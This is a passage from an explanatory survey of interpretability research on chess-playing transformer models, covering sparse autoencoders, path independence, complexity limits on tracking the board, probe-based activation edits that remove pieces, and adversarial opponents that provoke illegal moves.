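where *b* is a fixed vector, each *d* is a direction of length 1, and each *f* is a number, never negative, that measures how strongly a feature is present. The training penalty is the reconstruction error plus a multiple of the sum of the *f* values, which pushes most of them to zero. Researchers hope that each feature will then stand for one understandable thing, such as a knight on f3.

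Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs on vectors taken after the sixth layer of Karvonen's 8-layer model. They compared the features with 768 properties, one for each of the 12 piece types on each of the 64 squares, and scored each SAE in two ways.

Coverage is the average F1 score of the single best feature for each property. Board reconstruction, the score from the previous section, combines all the features that reach 95% precision. The two scores can differ considerably. Suppose the two best features for detecting a knight on f3 each find a different half of the cases, with no false positives. Each has an F1 score of 0.67, which is also the coverage for that property. Together they find every case, so reconstruction is perfect for that property.

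Some SAE features detected a particular piece on a particular square. Others were more general, such as one for a rook threatening a queen anywhere on the board. Many reflected only surface properties of the text, such as the presence of certain tokens. The SAEs captured some of the board but reconstructed it less well than linear probes, which had an F1 score of 0.98. Karvonen and colleagues caution that their scores depend on which properties the researcher thought to include, so an SAE that divided up the position in an unexpected way would score poorly.

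Davis and colleagues compared linear probes on SAE features with linear probes on the original vectors of 768 numbers in their own 12-layer model. They trained an SAE with 12,288 features for each layer. Through the first six layers, the probes on SAE features got only 77% to 79% of squares right, about the same as the 78% from probes on the model's input vectors before any layer had run. They peaked at 88% after layer 10, while probes on the original vectors reached 95%.

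The SAEs' reconstructions were otherwise close to the originals, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97, so the missing board information is probably in the small part of the vector that the SAEs did not reproduce. Davis and colleagues mainly blame the lack of labels, and to a lesser extent information lost through sparsity. Without labels, an SAE learns whatever features reduce its penalty, even if they mix unrelated facts about the board. But only about 14 features were active at a time, fewer than the number of pieces on the board for most of a game, so the SAEs could not have given every piece its own feature.

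### Different move orders, same position

A player can often reach the same position by different routes. These two records, for example, put every piece on the same square:

`e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6`

`g1f3 b8c6 e2e4 e7e5`

If a model's activations depend only on the position, two move sequences that end in the same position should produce the same vector. Davis and colleagues tested this with 200,000 move sequences. They grouped the sequences by final position, kept groups of about ten or more, and measured the cosine similarity between the final vectors within each group. At every layer, these vectors were more alike than random pairs (*p* < 0.001). The average similarity was higher by 0.24 after layer 1, 0.49 after layer 6 and 0.70 after layer 12. At the last layer, the difference was 7.6 times the standard deviation among random pairs.

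Davis and colleagues conclude that the residual stream is path independent, but their test shows only that vectors from the same position are more alike than vectors from positions picked at random. A position that ten sequences reach is probably from an opening, so the vectors in a group also come from the same stage of the game and often follow the same last move. A fairer comparison would use other positions at the same move number, ideally ones that differ by a single piece.

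The steady rise in similarity towards the last layer is also hard to attribute to the model's representation of the board, because the probes recover the board most accurately at layers 6 to 8. The last layer's vector determines the model's prediction, and players tend to choose the same moves in the same position. Any model that predicts well should therefore produce similar final vectors for two move orders that reach the same position, however it makes its predictions.

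Information about the order of earlier moves can also help a model predict human games. Two games can have the same pieces on the same squares but different castling rights, and the move order may reveal something about the players' strength. The encoding of the board could still be path independent if the two games' activations differed only in directions that don't affect it. Researchers could test this by swapping the activations of two such games and checking whether the predicted moves stay the same.

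### One procedure or many rules

The model might compute the board code with many separate rules rather than one procedure that treats every square alike, even if different move sequences produce the same code. Researchers who analysed Othello-GPT in 2024 found signs of this. One neuron in the second layer becomes active when a player has just placed a disc on a4 and both b4 and c4 are occupied. It then shifts the board code towards showing b4, c4 and d4 as that player's.

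This is often right, because a disc on a4 captures b4 and c4 if they belong to the opponent and d4 belongs to the player. But the neuron doesn't check the colours, so it is sometimes wrong and later layers have to correct the board. The neuron also does nothing when the same pattern occurs elsewhere on the board. The board code for individual tiles often strengthens and weakens over the first few layers, as expected if the model adds up many unreliable rules.

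The same researchers found 610 neurons with F1 scores above 0.99 for detecting the arrangements of discs that make a particular move legal. Neurons in just three layers covered about three quarters of the 1,036 possible arrangements. Disabling such neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of the relevant move by only 1.5 percentage points on average, so the model does not depend heavily on any one of them. The researchers thought a collection of independent rules was the most likely explanation, but they could not rule out a compact algorithm working alongside it.

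The evidence from chess is less direct. Marosi and Antal's model improved at answering knight checks without improving at blocking other checks, which fits a collection of separate rules, at least for choosing moves. The SAE feature for a rook threatening a queen seems to count against separate rules because it responds to that threat anywhere on the board. But the feature could combine the results of many rules for particular squares, so finding it doesn't show how the model computes it.

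### What a fixed number of layers can track

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) proved in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that, if a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can read UCI moves and always produce the correct board for games of any length.

Their proof uses a position with a black rook on a8 and black queens on b8, c8, d8 and e8. Black can swap the pieces on a8 and c8 with six moves:

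`a8a7 c8c6 a7c7 c6a6 c7c8 a6a8`

Between these moves, White moves a piece back and forth between a1 and b1. Rooks and queens can both move in straight lines, so the UCI record is the same whichever of the two pieces is the rook. Similar sequences swap any other pair. Joining these sequences can turn any series of rearrangements of five objects into a chess game. A model that always tracked the rook's position correctly could then follow an object through any such series.

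Following five objects in this way is as hard as any problem in NC¹, the class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Earlier work had shown that transformers with a fixed number of layers can only solve problems in TC⁰, a class for circuits of constant depth. The limit on chess therefore depends on the assumption that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, which most complexity theorists believe but nobody had proved by 2024.

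The question still appears to be open in December 2026. The proof of VP ≠ VNP that Anthropic released in November doesn't settle it, because that result concerns the size of the circuits needed to compute certain polynomials by addition and multiplication (*VP ≠ VNP*, a 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity). *M²RNN* (2026), a paper on recurrent networks, describes chess tracking as strictly beyond transformers, but this is true only if the conjecture is.

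The limit also matters less for real games, because it concerns games of unlimited length. For games up to a set length, a network with enough layers can work out the board. It could combine neighbouring moves into pairs, then pairs into groups of four, and so on, covering 128 moves in seven rounds, though each round might take more than one layer.

Merrill and colleagues' experiments suggest that the number of layers matters in practice too. On a closely related problem of combining rearrangements, transformers needed more layers as the sequences got longer, while a recurrent network needed only one layer at every length tested. The transformers also needed more layers for longer versions of a problem that constant-depth circuits can solve, so there may be solutions that are hard to find through training.

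The proof also depends on the notation. PGN would put an R or a Q in front of each of Black's six moves, so the latest move to a8 or c8 would show which piece was there. Merrill and colleagues note that standard notation may make the board easier to track. Probes are more accurate on Karvonen's PGN models than on Davis and colleagues' UCI model, but the models and test positions differ in too many other ways to attribute this to the notation. A better test would be to train PGN and UCI models of the same depth on the same games and compare probe accuracy for pieces that have moved once, twice or ten times. If tracing a piece back through its moves uses up layers, accuracy should fall faster with the number of moves in the UCI model.

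## Editing the board inside the model to change its moves

Researchers can also use a probe's weights to change the board that the probe reads. For example, they can remove a pawn from a model's activations without changing the game record. If the model uses this board to choose its moves, it should stop moving that pawn and start making moves that the pawn had blocked. Karvonen tested this on the two models trained on Lichess games, and later studies repeated the test on a model trained on UCI notation.

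### Removing the pawn on c2

Karvonen illustrates the method with a position where White has a pawn on c2:

1. Give the model the game so far and take its most likely character at each step until it has completed a move. Here the move is c3, which advances the c2 pawn one square.
2. Delete that pawn from a copy of the position in a chess program.
3. Take the 512 weights that the c2 probe uses for "my pawn", and subtract a multiple of them from the residual stream while the model processes the same text as before.
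4. Sample five new moves at a temperature of 1.0, which means drawing each character with the probability that the model gives it.
5. Check each of the five moves against the position without the pawn.

The edit in step 3 is

*x*′ = *x* + *αp*

where *x* is the residual-stream vector after a layer, *p* is the list of weights for one piece on one square, and *α* is the edit scale. A negative *α* removes the piece and a positive one adds it. Karvonen first rescales *p* to length 1, so *α* alone sets the size of the edit.

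Subtracting *p* always lowers the probe's score for a pawn on c2, because *p* comes from the probe's own weights. A large enough edit will change the probe's classification of the square even if the rest of the model is unaffected, so the informative result is how the edit affects the model's moves.

Which piece the researcher deletes also matters. Karvonen explains in the blog post *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* that deleting a random piece would leave most of the model's moves legal, so even an edit with no effect would appear to succeed. Deleting the piece the model is most likely to move makes its first choice illegal.

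### Legal moves with and without the edit

Karvonen tested 5,000 positions, which gives 25,000 sampled moves for each model. The published code takes its positions from White's turns. The table shows the share of moves that were legal on each board:

| Model | Original board | Board without the piece |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, no edit | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 16 layers, edited | 85.4% | 92.0% |
| 8 layers, no edit | 99.8% | 41.0% |
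| 8 layers, edited | 81.8% | 90.4% |

Without an edit, about 41% of the model's moves are legal on the altered board. This is because the model doesn't always play its most likely move. Some of the sampled moves use other pieces, and most of those stay legal when the chosen piece is removed. The edit raised the share of legal moves from 40.5% to 92.0% in the larger model and from 41.0% to 90.4% in the smaller one.

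A successful edit should cause part of the fall on the original board. Karvonen gives the example of a white queen on d3. With the c2 pawn gone, the queen can move to c2, but that move is illegal on the original board because White's own pawn is on that square.

The two columns give a minimum for how often this happens. The larger edited model made legal moves 92.0% of the time on the altered board and 85.4% of the time on the original, so at least 6.6% of its moves were legal only without the deleted piece. For the smaller model the minimum is 8.6%. These moves are stronger evidence than the drop in illegal moves. An edit could stop the model from moving a pawn simply by making that move's characters less likely, but this would not explain why the model moves other pieces to or through the pawn's square. Without the edit, at most 0.2% of the model's moves were illegal on the original board.

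The remaining 8.0% of the larger model's moves were illegal on the altered board. Some may still have moved the deleted piece, and others may have been nonsense. Karvonen's totals do not separate the two.

The 92.0% figure is the share of individual moves that were legal, although Karvonen describes an edit as successful only if all five moves are legal. At that rate, all five must be legal in at least 60% of positions. If errors were independent, all five would be legal in about 66%.

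### Which layers to edit

For these results, Karvonen edited several layers of each model, changing each layer with the weights of that layer's probe. Editing worked best at layers 5 to 8 in the smaller model and at layers 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 in the larger one. Karvonen also tried editing one layer at a time in the 8-layer model. The table shows those results beside the probe accuracies given earlier from the code's short test run.

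| Layer | Legal moves on the altered board | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | 74.5% |
| 2 | 23.0% | 74.6% |
| 3 | 47.6% | 76.8% |
| 4 | 73.4% | 80.3% |
| 5 | 85.5% | 86.3% |
| 6 | 77.2% | 98.1% |
| 7 | 56.8% | 97.8% |
| 8 | 42.5% | 96.1% |

Editing only the best single layer comes within five percentage points of the 90.4% achieved by editing four layers. Karvonen's table caption calls this layer "layer 4" because the caption's numbering starts at zero, while the column headings start at one. Single-layer edits need a larger scale, and their results depend heavily on which layer is edited.

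The results for the later layers are consistent with the model reading the board before choosing a move. No other layer can use an edit made after layer 8, and the resulting 42.5% is close to the 41.0% without an edit. An edit after layer 5 leaves three layers that can respond to the missing piece.

Edits after layers 1 and 2 fail for a different reason. They score far below 41%, so they must be damaging the model's predictions. The probes for these layers are no more accurate than probes on an untrained network, which suggests that their weights have little to do with any particular pawn. Subtracting a large multiple of those weights mostly adds noise.

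Probe accuracy peaks at layer 6, but edits work better after layer 5, possibly because layer 6 already uses some of the board information. Davis and colleagues found a similar pattern in their 12-layer model, in an analysis that appears only in their preprint. Edits to the input vectors or after layer 1 had very little effect. Edits worked best after layers 3 to 7 and less well after later layers, although probe accuracy was highest at layers 7 and 8. Davis and colleagues conclude that very early edits come before the model has encoded the information, and late edits come after the model has used it.

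In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board state their probes decode has no causal role in most of their models, but they probe only the last layer and don't edit the board state.

### How large the edit should be

If the scale is too small, the model repeats its original move, which is now illegal. If it is too large, the model produces random characters. Karvonen got the best results with a scale of 1.5 in the 8-layer model and 2.0 in the 16-layer model, and found that editing more layers generally required a smaller scale. These scales came from a limited search, and the published figures are the best found.

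A fixed scale subtracts the same amount in every position, even if the piece's score is much higher in some than in others. Karvonen therefore also tried calculating the scale from a target score. Let *A* be the activation vector, *P* the probe's weights for the piece, and *V* the vector to subtract. After an edit of size *s*, the probe's score for the piece is

(*A* − *sV*) · *P* = *A* · *P* − *s*(*V* · *P*)

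Setting this equal to a target *t* gives

*s* = (*A* · *P* − *t*) / (*V* · *P*)

The invented example from the section on training probes shows how this works. The activation vector was (2, −1, 1) and the weights for a white knight on f3 were (1, −0.5, 0.5), which gave a score of 3. Let *V* be the knight's weights rescaled to length 1. Then *V* · *P* is the original length of the weights, about 1.22. With a target of −10, which Karvonen found to work well,

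*s* = (3 + 10) / 1.22 ≈ 10.6

and the edited vector is about (−6.67, 3.33, −3.33). The scores change as follows:

| Contents of f3 | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0 |
| White knight | 3 | −10 |
| Black pawn | 1 | −3.33 |

The probe now gives "empty" a probability of 97%. But in Karvonen's experiments, this method did 1 to 2 percentage points worse than a single fixed scale. This may be because the calculation controls only the probe's score, and the same score may affect later layers differently in different positions.

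Karvonen also estimated how well edits could work with an ideal scale. For each position, the code in *chess_llm_interpretability* tries a range of scales, samples five moves at each, and keeps the highest count of legal moves. About 98% of moves were legal with this method. A comment in the code calls the result an upper bound, since nobody would know the best scale in advance.

Part of the increase from 92% to 98% could be luck. If every scale produced legal moves 92% of the time in every position, keeping the better of two sets of five moves would still raise the rate to about 98%, and keeping the best of three would raise it to about 99%. Real positions probably differ in difficulty, which would make the effect of luck smaller. A fairer estimate would choose the scale with one set of samples and measure legality with another.

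Simply subtracting the piece's vector worked better than three more complicated edits Karvonen tried. One used gradient descent to adjust the activations step by step until the probe classified the square as empty. Another was based on vector projection, and the third added the square's "empty" vector while subtracting the piece's vector.

### Effects on the other pawns

After Karvonen's edit, the probe's heat map for White's pawns no longer shows one on c2. But the other pawns have also become less distinct, so the edit changed more than the intended square.

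In the worked example, the edit targeted the white knight but also lowered the black pawn's score from 1 to −3.33, because the two lists of weights overlap. Some overlap is unavoidable in Karvonen's models because the probes for one player's turns have 64 × 13 = 832 lists of weights, and a space of 512 dimensions can't hold 832 directions that are all perpendicular to each other.

The heat map also suggests that the model represents pawns on different squares in related ways. If every pawn had its own unrelated direction, removing one pawn's direction should affect the other pawns no more than it affects knights or empty squares. One example can't establish this, but researchers could test it by measuring how each edit changes all 832 scores.

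The legal-move rate can easily miss this kind of damage. If an edit intended for the c2 pawn also erased the b2 pawn, the model would stop moving the b2 pawn, but most of its other moves would still be legal, so the rate would hardly change. A stricter test would check whether the unaffected pieces keep roughly the same share of the probability, allowing for the moves that the missing pawn makes possible.

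### Scaling the edit to the activation

Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)*, studied the scale in their 12-layer UCI model. They make the edit proportional to the length of the activation after layer normalisation, a step that transformers use to keep vectors at a similar size:

*x*′ = *x* + *η* · ‖LayerNorm(*x*)‖ · *u* / ‖*u*‖

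The bars stand for the length of a vector, and *η* is the edit scale. The vector *u* is the probe's vector for the piece, with a minus sign if the edit removes the piece. At *η* = 0.5, the edit is half as long as the normalised activation. Karvonen's scale gives the length of the edit directly, so a value of 1.5 on that scale can't be compared with *η* = 0.5.

They also measured success differently. Instead of sampling moves, they used the total probability on legal tokens:

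*P*(*y* | *B*) = Σ *y*ᵥ, summed over every token *v* that is legal on board *B*

Here *y* is the model's list of probabilities, and the legal-move probability mass is the total probability it gives to legal moves. In one opening, the model put 76.4% of its probability on moving White's e4 pawn. After an edit with *η* = 1 removed that pawn, the model put 39% on moving the d2 pawn and 30% on moving the g1 knight. Both can move on the altered board, so the legal-move probability mass was at least 69%.

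Davis and Sukthankar tested 41 scales between 0 and 2 on the first 25 moves by each player in 500 games. They found that the best scale at move *x* is approximately

*H*(*x*) = 0.3 + 0.7*e*⁻ˣ

which gives these values:

| Move | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best scale | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The best scale shrinks exponentially as the game gets longer, but nearly all of the decline is over by move 4. After that, a fixed scale of 0.3 would be almost the same as the best one. A scale that is too large does little harm on the first move, but in later moves the range of scales that work is narrow and keeps narrowing as the game goes on.

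Davis and Sukthankar suggest that the best scale falls because each new token contributes proportionally less to the residual stream than the ones before it. They suspect that the range narrows because later positions contain more detailed information, which a large edit can overwrite. They did not test either explanation. The first fits the formula poorly, since one token's share of a growing text should keep shrinking long after move 4. The best scale might also fall because the probes fit the opening badly. If they were like the probes in the group's 2026 article, they learned from the last few tokens of each game. An imprecise direction might need a larger scale to have the same effect.

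### Comparing the edits with controls

Davis and colleagues (2026) fix the scale at 0.5 and compare several kinds of edit across 498,058 samples. At every fifth token from the 5th to the 35th, they find the square that the model rates most likely, identify the piece on it, and subtract the probe's vector for that piece. They then judge the model's output against the board without that piece.

They compare this with two other edits. One adds a random vector of the same length as the probe's. The other adds the model's own activation from six tokens later in the same game, and they judge it against the board at that later point.

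| Edit | Board used to judge legality | Average legal-move probability mass |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0.997 |
| None | Without the piece | 0.410 |
| Linear probe | Without the piece | 0.888 |
| Later activation | Original | 0.550 |
| Later activation | Six tokens later | 0.620 |

The figure of 0.410 comes from a second batch of samples. Davis and colleagues explain that the model assigns an average of about 60% of its probability to the most likely move, and removing the piece makes that move illegal.

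The random vectors left the model's top token unchanged in 98.75% of cases, compared with 0.05% for the probe edits, so the direction of the edit must matter as well as its size. But random vectors are a weak control. In a space of 768 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any particular direction, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.04, so it barely changes the scores for any piece. A stronger control would subtract the probe's vector for a different piece and check that the model kept its original move.

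Adding the later activation made the model worse on both boards, and Davis and colleagues conclude that this activation contains too much information. But the comparison is flawed because, without promotions, six tokens are three individual moves, so the opponent is to move on the later board. The edit also adds the later activation to the current one without removing anything, which mixes two positions with different players to move. It's therefore not surprising that many of the predictions were illegal on both boards.

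The preprint's overall average of 0.888 includes probe edits in early layers, which had little effect according to its analysis by layer. Edits in the best layers must therefore have scored above 0.888.

All these studies report success rates of around 90%, but they count different things:

| Study | What the percentage measures | No edit | Edited | Reduction in illegal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
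| Karvonen, 16 layers | Complete sampled moves that are legal | 40.5% | 92.0% | 87% |
| Karvonen, 8 layers | Complete sampled moves that are legal | 41.0% | 90.4% | 84% |
| Davis and Sukthankar | Average probability on legal tokens, at a suitable scale | – | 92% | – |
| Davis and colleagues | Average probability on legal tokens, at a scale of 0.5 | 41.0% | 88.8% | 81% |

The two figures of 92% don't show that the methods work equally well, because the tests differ. Karvonen's model has to produce every character of a move that is legal on the altered board, which is harder than producing a single token. When the UCI model has to choose a starting square, it gets full credit for d2 if the pawn there has any legal move. The positions also differ, since Davis and colleagues tested only about the first nine moves by each player.

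The difference between 92% and 88.8% for the UCI model could be due to the scale. The 2026 article uses a scale of 0.5 throughout, but the earlier formula gives a best value near 0.3 for most of these positions.

### Moving pieces and removing queens

Researchers can also edit several squares at once by adding up the vectors. Davis and colleagues started from the game `e2e4 d7d5`, where the model gave 75.8% of its probability to capturing Black's d5 pawn with White's e4 pawn. They then applied this edit, in which *W* stands for the probe's weights for a black pawn on the given square:

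*u* = *W*(d7) + *W*(e5) − *W*(d5) − *W*(e7)

The edit puts the d5 pawn back on d7 and advances the e7 pawn to e5, which gives the position after `e2e4 e7e5`. White's e4 pawn is now blocked and has nothing to capture. After the edit, the model gave that pawn almost no probability and gave the d2 pawn 76%.

This shows that an edit can add pieces as well as remove them, since deleting the d5 pawn alone would have left the e4 pawn free to advance. But the result doesn't quite match what we'd expect after `e2e4 e7e5`. Human players usually move the knight from g1 next, so a model trained on their games should favour g1 over d2. Moving the d2 pawn is legal, but a more exact test would compare the edited model's probabilities with those of the unedited model given `e2e4 e7e5`.

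The preprint also breaks down about 286,000 edits that removed black pieces. The edits worked consistently for most pieces and squares but did worst for black queens on White's back rank, particularly on a1. Davis and colleagues suspect a connection with promotion, because black pawns promote on that rank and the model has trouble predicting the rare promotion tokens. But promotions are very unusual within the first 35 tokens of a game, and a black queen on a1 at that stage has more likely captured White's rook. The probes may have seen too few such positions to learn a good direction for them.

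The number of test cases does not explain which edits fail. For example, removing a black bishop from b7 worked much worse than removing one from b6, even though b7 had far more test cases.

### Edits based on sparse autoencoders

The edits described so far use probes trained on the original activations. Davis and colleagues also built edit vectors from their sparse autoencoders (SAEs), hoping that an SAE's separate features would allow more precise changes. They made the vectors in two ways:

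- They trained a linear probe on the SAE's features and used the SAE to convert its weights back into vectors of 768 numbers.
- They took the average features from positions with a certain piece on a certain square, and subtracted the average from positions without it.

They tested the vectors with the same procedure on another 403,848 samples. The article's abstract gives a success rate of 88% for the linear probes and 41% for the SAEs. But the model also scores 41.0% without any edit, so the SAE edits had almost no effect. Both kinds of SAE edit did slightly better than no edit. The differences were statistically significant (*p* < 0.00001), but with this many samples even a tiny improvement can be. Davis and colleagues consider the improvement too small to be useful.

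They mainly blame the lack of labels in training, as they do for the SAEs' poor results at reading the board. Another problem with the second method may be that subtracting the difference between the averages changes much more than the knight. Positions with a white knight on f3 differ from other positions in many ways, including how far the game has gone and whether White has castled, and the difference between the averages includes all of these.

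The choice of scale may also have put the SAE edits at a disadvantage. Davis and colleagues used the same procedure and the same scale, 0.5, for both kinds of vector. A vector that points only partly in the right direction may need a larger scale to remove a piece, so searching for the best scale for each method separately would give a fairer comparison.

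## Testing legality in unfamiliar games

Legal-move rates above 99.9% were measured in games like those in the training data, so they are weak evidence about positions that rarely occur in such games. Researchers have therefore tested models after random openings and against opponents that try to provoke illegal moves. The models do much worse in these tests, although some published failure rates also count mistakes that may have little to do with how well the model tracks the board.

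### Why checking one move is a weak test

A model can make legal moves almost all the time without tracking the state of the game. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give the example of a game like Connect Four, in which two players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. The only illegal move is choosing a full column. If each column can hold 1,000 discs, a model that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

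A random guess is rarely legal in chess, where a typical position allows about 30 of the 1,968 moves that UCI can express. But checking a single move has the same weakness, because different positions can allow the same moves. A model that had lost track of Black's a7 pawn in the earlier example could still pass the test on White's turn.

Vafa and colleagues therefore test longer continuations. They rely on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages, which implies that any two different states of such a game can be told apart by some possibly long sequence of moves that is legal from only one of them. If two games reach the same state, a model should accept the same continuations after both, which they call compression. If two games reach different states, the model should accept a continuation that tells them apart only after the game where it is legal, which they call distinction.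 They count a continuation as accepted if the model gives every token in it a probability above 1%.

These tests were applied to Othello but not to chess. The Othello model trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression, while the one trained on championship games scored 0.00. The zero is hard to interpret because the test uses a 1% probability threshold. A model of human play might give a poor but legal move a probability of 1.1% after one move order and 0.9% after another that reaches the same position. This would count as a failure even if the model represented the board correctly both times.

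In another test, which needs no threshold, they replaced some of each model's moves with random legal ones and checked whether the rest of its moves were legal. When they replaced 10% of the moves, the random-game model completed 97% of games without an error, compared with 5% for the championship model. However, the championship model was also trained on far fewer games.

### Soundness

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity avoid the threshold by looking only at the move a model actually chooses. Let *W*(*s*) be the set of legal continuations after a legal sequence of moves *s*, and let *m*(*s*) be the model's choice. The model is sound if

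*m*(*s*) ∈ *W*(*s*) for every legal sequence *s* after which the game is not over

A sound model only has to find one legal move in every position, even if it treats other legal moves as impossible. Balogh and Jelasity chose this goal because theoretical results show that a model can't learn the exact set of legal sequences from examples alone, even for simple formal languages. Under reasonable assumptions, it can learn to produce only legal sequences.

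Testing can't prove that a model is sound, because a single illegal move in an untested game would disprove it. By this strict standard, a model with a legal-move rate of 99.98% is unsound. It is more useful to know how often, and by what means, an opponent can make a model play an illegal move.

### An opponent that looks for illegal replies

Balogh and Jelasity's strongest attack plays White and makes only legal moves. Before each move, it tries every legal option *a* and finds the illegal reply *b* that the model considers most likely:

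score(*a*) = max *M*(*b* | *s*, *a*), taken over every illegal reply *b*

Here *M* is the probability that the model gives to the reply. The attack plays the move with the highest score. Suppose White has three legal moves, and the most likely illegal replies to them have probabilities of 2%, 30% and 9%. The attack plays the second move. If the model still replies legally, the attack repeats the search on its next turn.

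They compared this with three simpler opponents:

- One plays a random legal move.
- One plays the legal move that the model considers least likely, an idea taken from Vafa and colleagues.
- One plays the legal move that the model considers most likely, which amounts to letting the model play both sides while correcting White's illegal moves.

They also tried an attack aimed at the board probe, which the next section covers.

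In the test, each of the 24 models described earlier played on from 1,000 openings taken from its own training games. Each opening was ten moves long, five by each player. The models always chose the most probable token, so a model played only one possible game from each opening unless its opponent played at random.

None of the models was sound, and the search for illegal replies was the strongest attack on each. The next table gives the results for the next-token model trained on 10 million random games, which had a legal-move rate of 99.86% on ordinary test games. An attack succeeds if the model makes an illegal move or predicts the end of a game that isn't over. The last column is the total minus the two published categories.

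| How the opponent chooses | All failures | Illegal move | Wrong ending | Neither category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely illegal reply | 97.2% | 44.5% | 50.2% | 2.5% |
| Random legal move | 67.3% | 9.3% | 16.4% | 41.6% |
| Least likely legal move | 51.6% | 25.6% | 3.7% | 22.3% |
| Most likely legal move | 17.2% | 6.0% | 9.2% | 2.0% |

The headline figure of 97.2% falls to 44.5% when only illegal moves count. This is still far higher than expected from the model's ordinary error rate of 0.14% per move. Games against the strongest attack lasted about 52 moves after the opening, half of them by the model, so at that rate only about 4% of these games would contain an illegal move.

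Counting only illegal moves also changes some of the comparisons. Playing the least likely move forced nearly three times as many illegal moves from this model as playing at random did. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the two strategies work about equally well, which is true of the total success rates for most models. The benefit of more training data is clearer too. Against models trained on 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random games, the strongest attack's total success rate hardly changed, at 99.6%, 99.9% and 97.2%, but the share of games in which it forced an illegal move fell from 84.2% to 69.5% and then 44.5%.

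### Wrongly predicted endings

Each training game ends with a special token, which the model learns to predict. The test for soundness counts this prediction as an error if legal moves remain. But many Lichess games end while legal moves remain, for example by resignation, so a model that imitated Lichess players perfectly would fail the test.

This matters most when the opponent plays the moves that the Lichess next-token model gives the highest probability. The model failed in 28.7% of these games, but it made an illegal move in only 3.0% and wrongly predicted the end of the game in 21.2%. Many of these wrong predictions may have come at points where a human player would have resigned.

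Resignation can't explain the wrong endings predicted by the model trained on random games, because all of its training games continued until they ended under the rules. That model seems unreliable at detecting when a game is over. In a separate test on games ending in checkmate or stalemate, it predicted the end after the final move, and at no earlier point, in only 68% of cases.

### Random openings

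On ordinary openings, the next-token model trained on 16 million Lichess games looked much more robust than the random-game models. The strongest attack against it succeeded in 38% to 39% of games. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the model was benefiting from familiar positions. It has learned to play good moves as well as legal ones, so it puts most of its probability on a few moves and tends to steer the game towards positions like those in its training data.

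To test this, they started the model from 1,000 openings made of random legal moves, none of them in the training set. The lengths in this table count both players' moves:

| How the opponent chooses | 10 ordinary moves | 20 random moves | 40 random moves | 60 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely illegal reply | 38–39% | 66.7% | 78.5% | 86.4% |
| Random legal move | 10.7% | 24.4% | 36.0% | 49.5% |
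| Least likely legal move | About 7% | 16.5% | 27.0% | 37.4% |
| Most likely legal move | 28.7% | 20.3% | 24.4% | 35.1% |

The model failed more often after longer random openings. After 60 random moves, it failed in about half the games even against an opponent that wasn't looking for weaknesses. This supports the idea that the model does well on ordinary openings partly because the positions are familiar.

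The size of the effect is less certain, because the random openings were also longer than the ordinary ones, and Balogh and Jelasity did not test ordinary openings of 20, 40 or 60 moves. A game that starts from move 60 is closer to the maximum length of the training games, and many of the models fail beyond that length. Balogh and Jelasity also separated illegal moves from wrong endings only for the ordinary openings, so the published figures don't show how many of the failures in the 86.4% were illegal moves.

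The results also hold when the model doesn't always choose the most probable token. When the Lichess model sampled from its four most probable tokens, the strongest attack succeeded in 65.4% of games from ordinary openings.

### Games longer than the training games

No training game was longer than 150 moves. Many of the models became extremely unreliable soon after a test game passed that length, especially those trained on large datasets with the uniform objective, which spreads the target over all legal moves.

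This probably explains most of the failures in the "neither category" column above. Balogh and Jelasity don't explain these failures, but they are most common where games last longest. For example, the Lichess model trained on the uniform objective failed in 91.4% of games against random moves. It made an illegal move in 15.1% and predicted a wrong ending in 1.6%, which leaves about 75% in neither category. These games lasted an average of 132 moves after the ten-move opening.

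The next-token model failed in only 10.7% of games against the same opponent, but its games lasted an average of 50 moves. It had learned to play well, so it presumably checkmated the random player in most games. The uniform model had learned to treat all legal moves alike, so its games continued until they ran past the training length. The two models made illegal moves at similar rates, roughly one in every 500 moves for the next-token model and one in 440 for the uniform model.

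Balogh and Jelasity take the breakdown after 150 moves as a sign that the models don't use an abstract board representation that is independent of the game's length. A simpler possible cause is the models' GPT-2 design, which learns a separate vector for each position in the text and adds it to the embedding of the token there. The vectors for positions beyond the end of the longest training game are never trained, so the model gets unfamiliar input there even if it has represented the board well up to that point.

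Another 24 models they trained give some support to this explanation. These use the LLaMA design, which encodes a token's position by rotating vectors through angles that depend on it, so there are no untrained position vectors. Some of these models could still make legal moves after move 150, particularly those trained on the uniform objective. But the LLaMA models were less sound overall, and most of their errors came before move 150. The strongest attack succeeded against the Lichess next-token version in 65.9% of games from ordinary openings, so the length limit can't be the only weakness.

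### Wrong boards and wrong rules

A model can make an illegal move because it tracks the board incorrectly or because it misapplies a rule. Balogh and Jelasity sorted the errors into seven types. Only two of these, moving from an empty square and moving an opponent's piece, clearly indicate a wrong board. The models' most common errors were usually to choose a piece of their own that couldn't move, or to make a move such as jumping over a piece or putting the king next to the enemy king. Models trained on random games had the most trouble with king moves, while next-token models trained on large sets of human or engine games had the most trouble with pawns.

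A model that receives the board as input doesn't need to track it, so its illegal moves come from applying the rules. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a transformer with 270 million parameters in this way. The input was a text description of the position, and the target was Stockfish's best move. They removed every position that could arise only through promotion, such as one with three white queens, and then tested the model on positions of this kind and on other unfamiliar arrangements:

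| Test positions | Legal moves |
|---|---|
| Familiar positions and puzzles | 100% |
| Puzzles with promoted pieces | 99.6% |
| Other positions with too many pieces of one type | 97.2% |
| Shuffled starting positions from the variant Chess960 | 96.5% |
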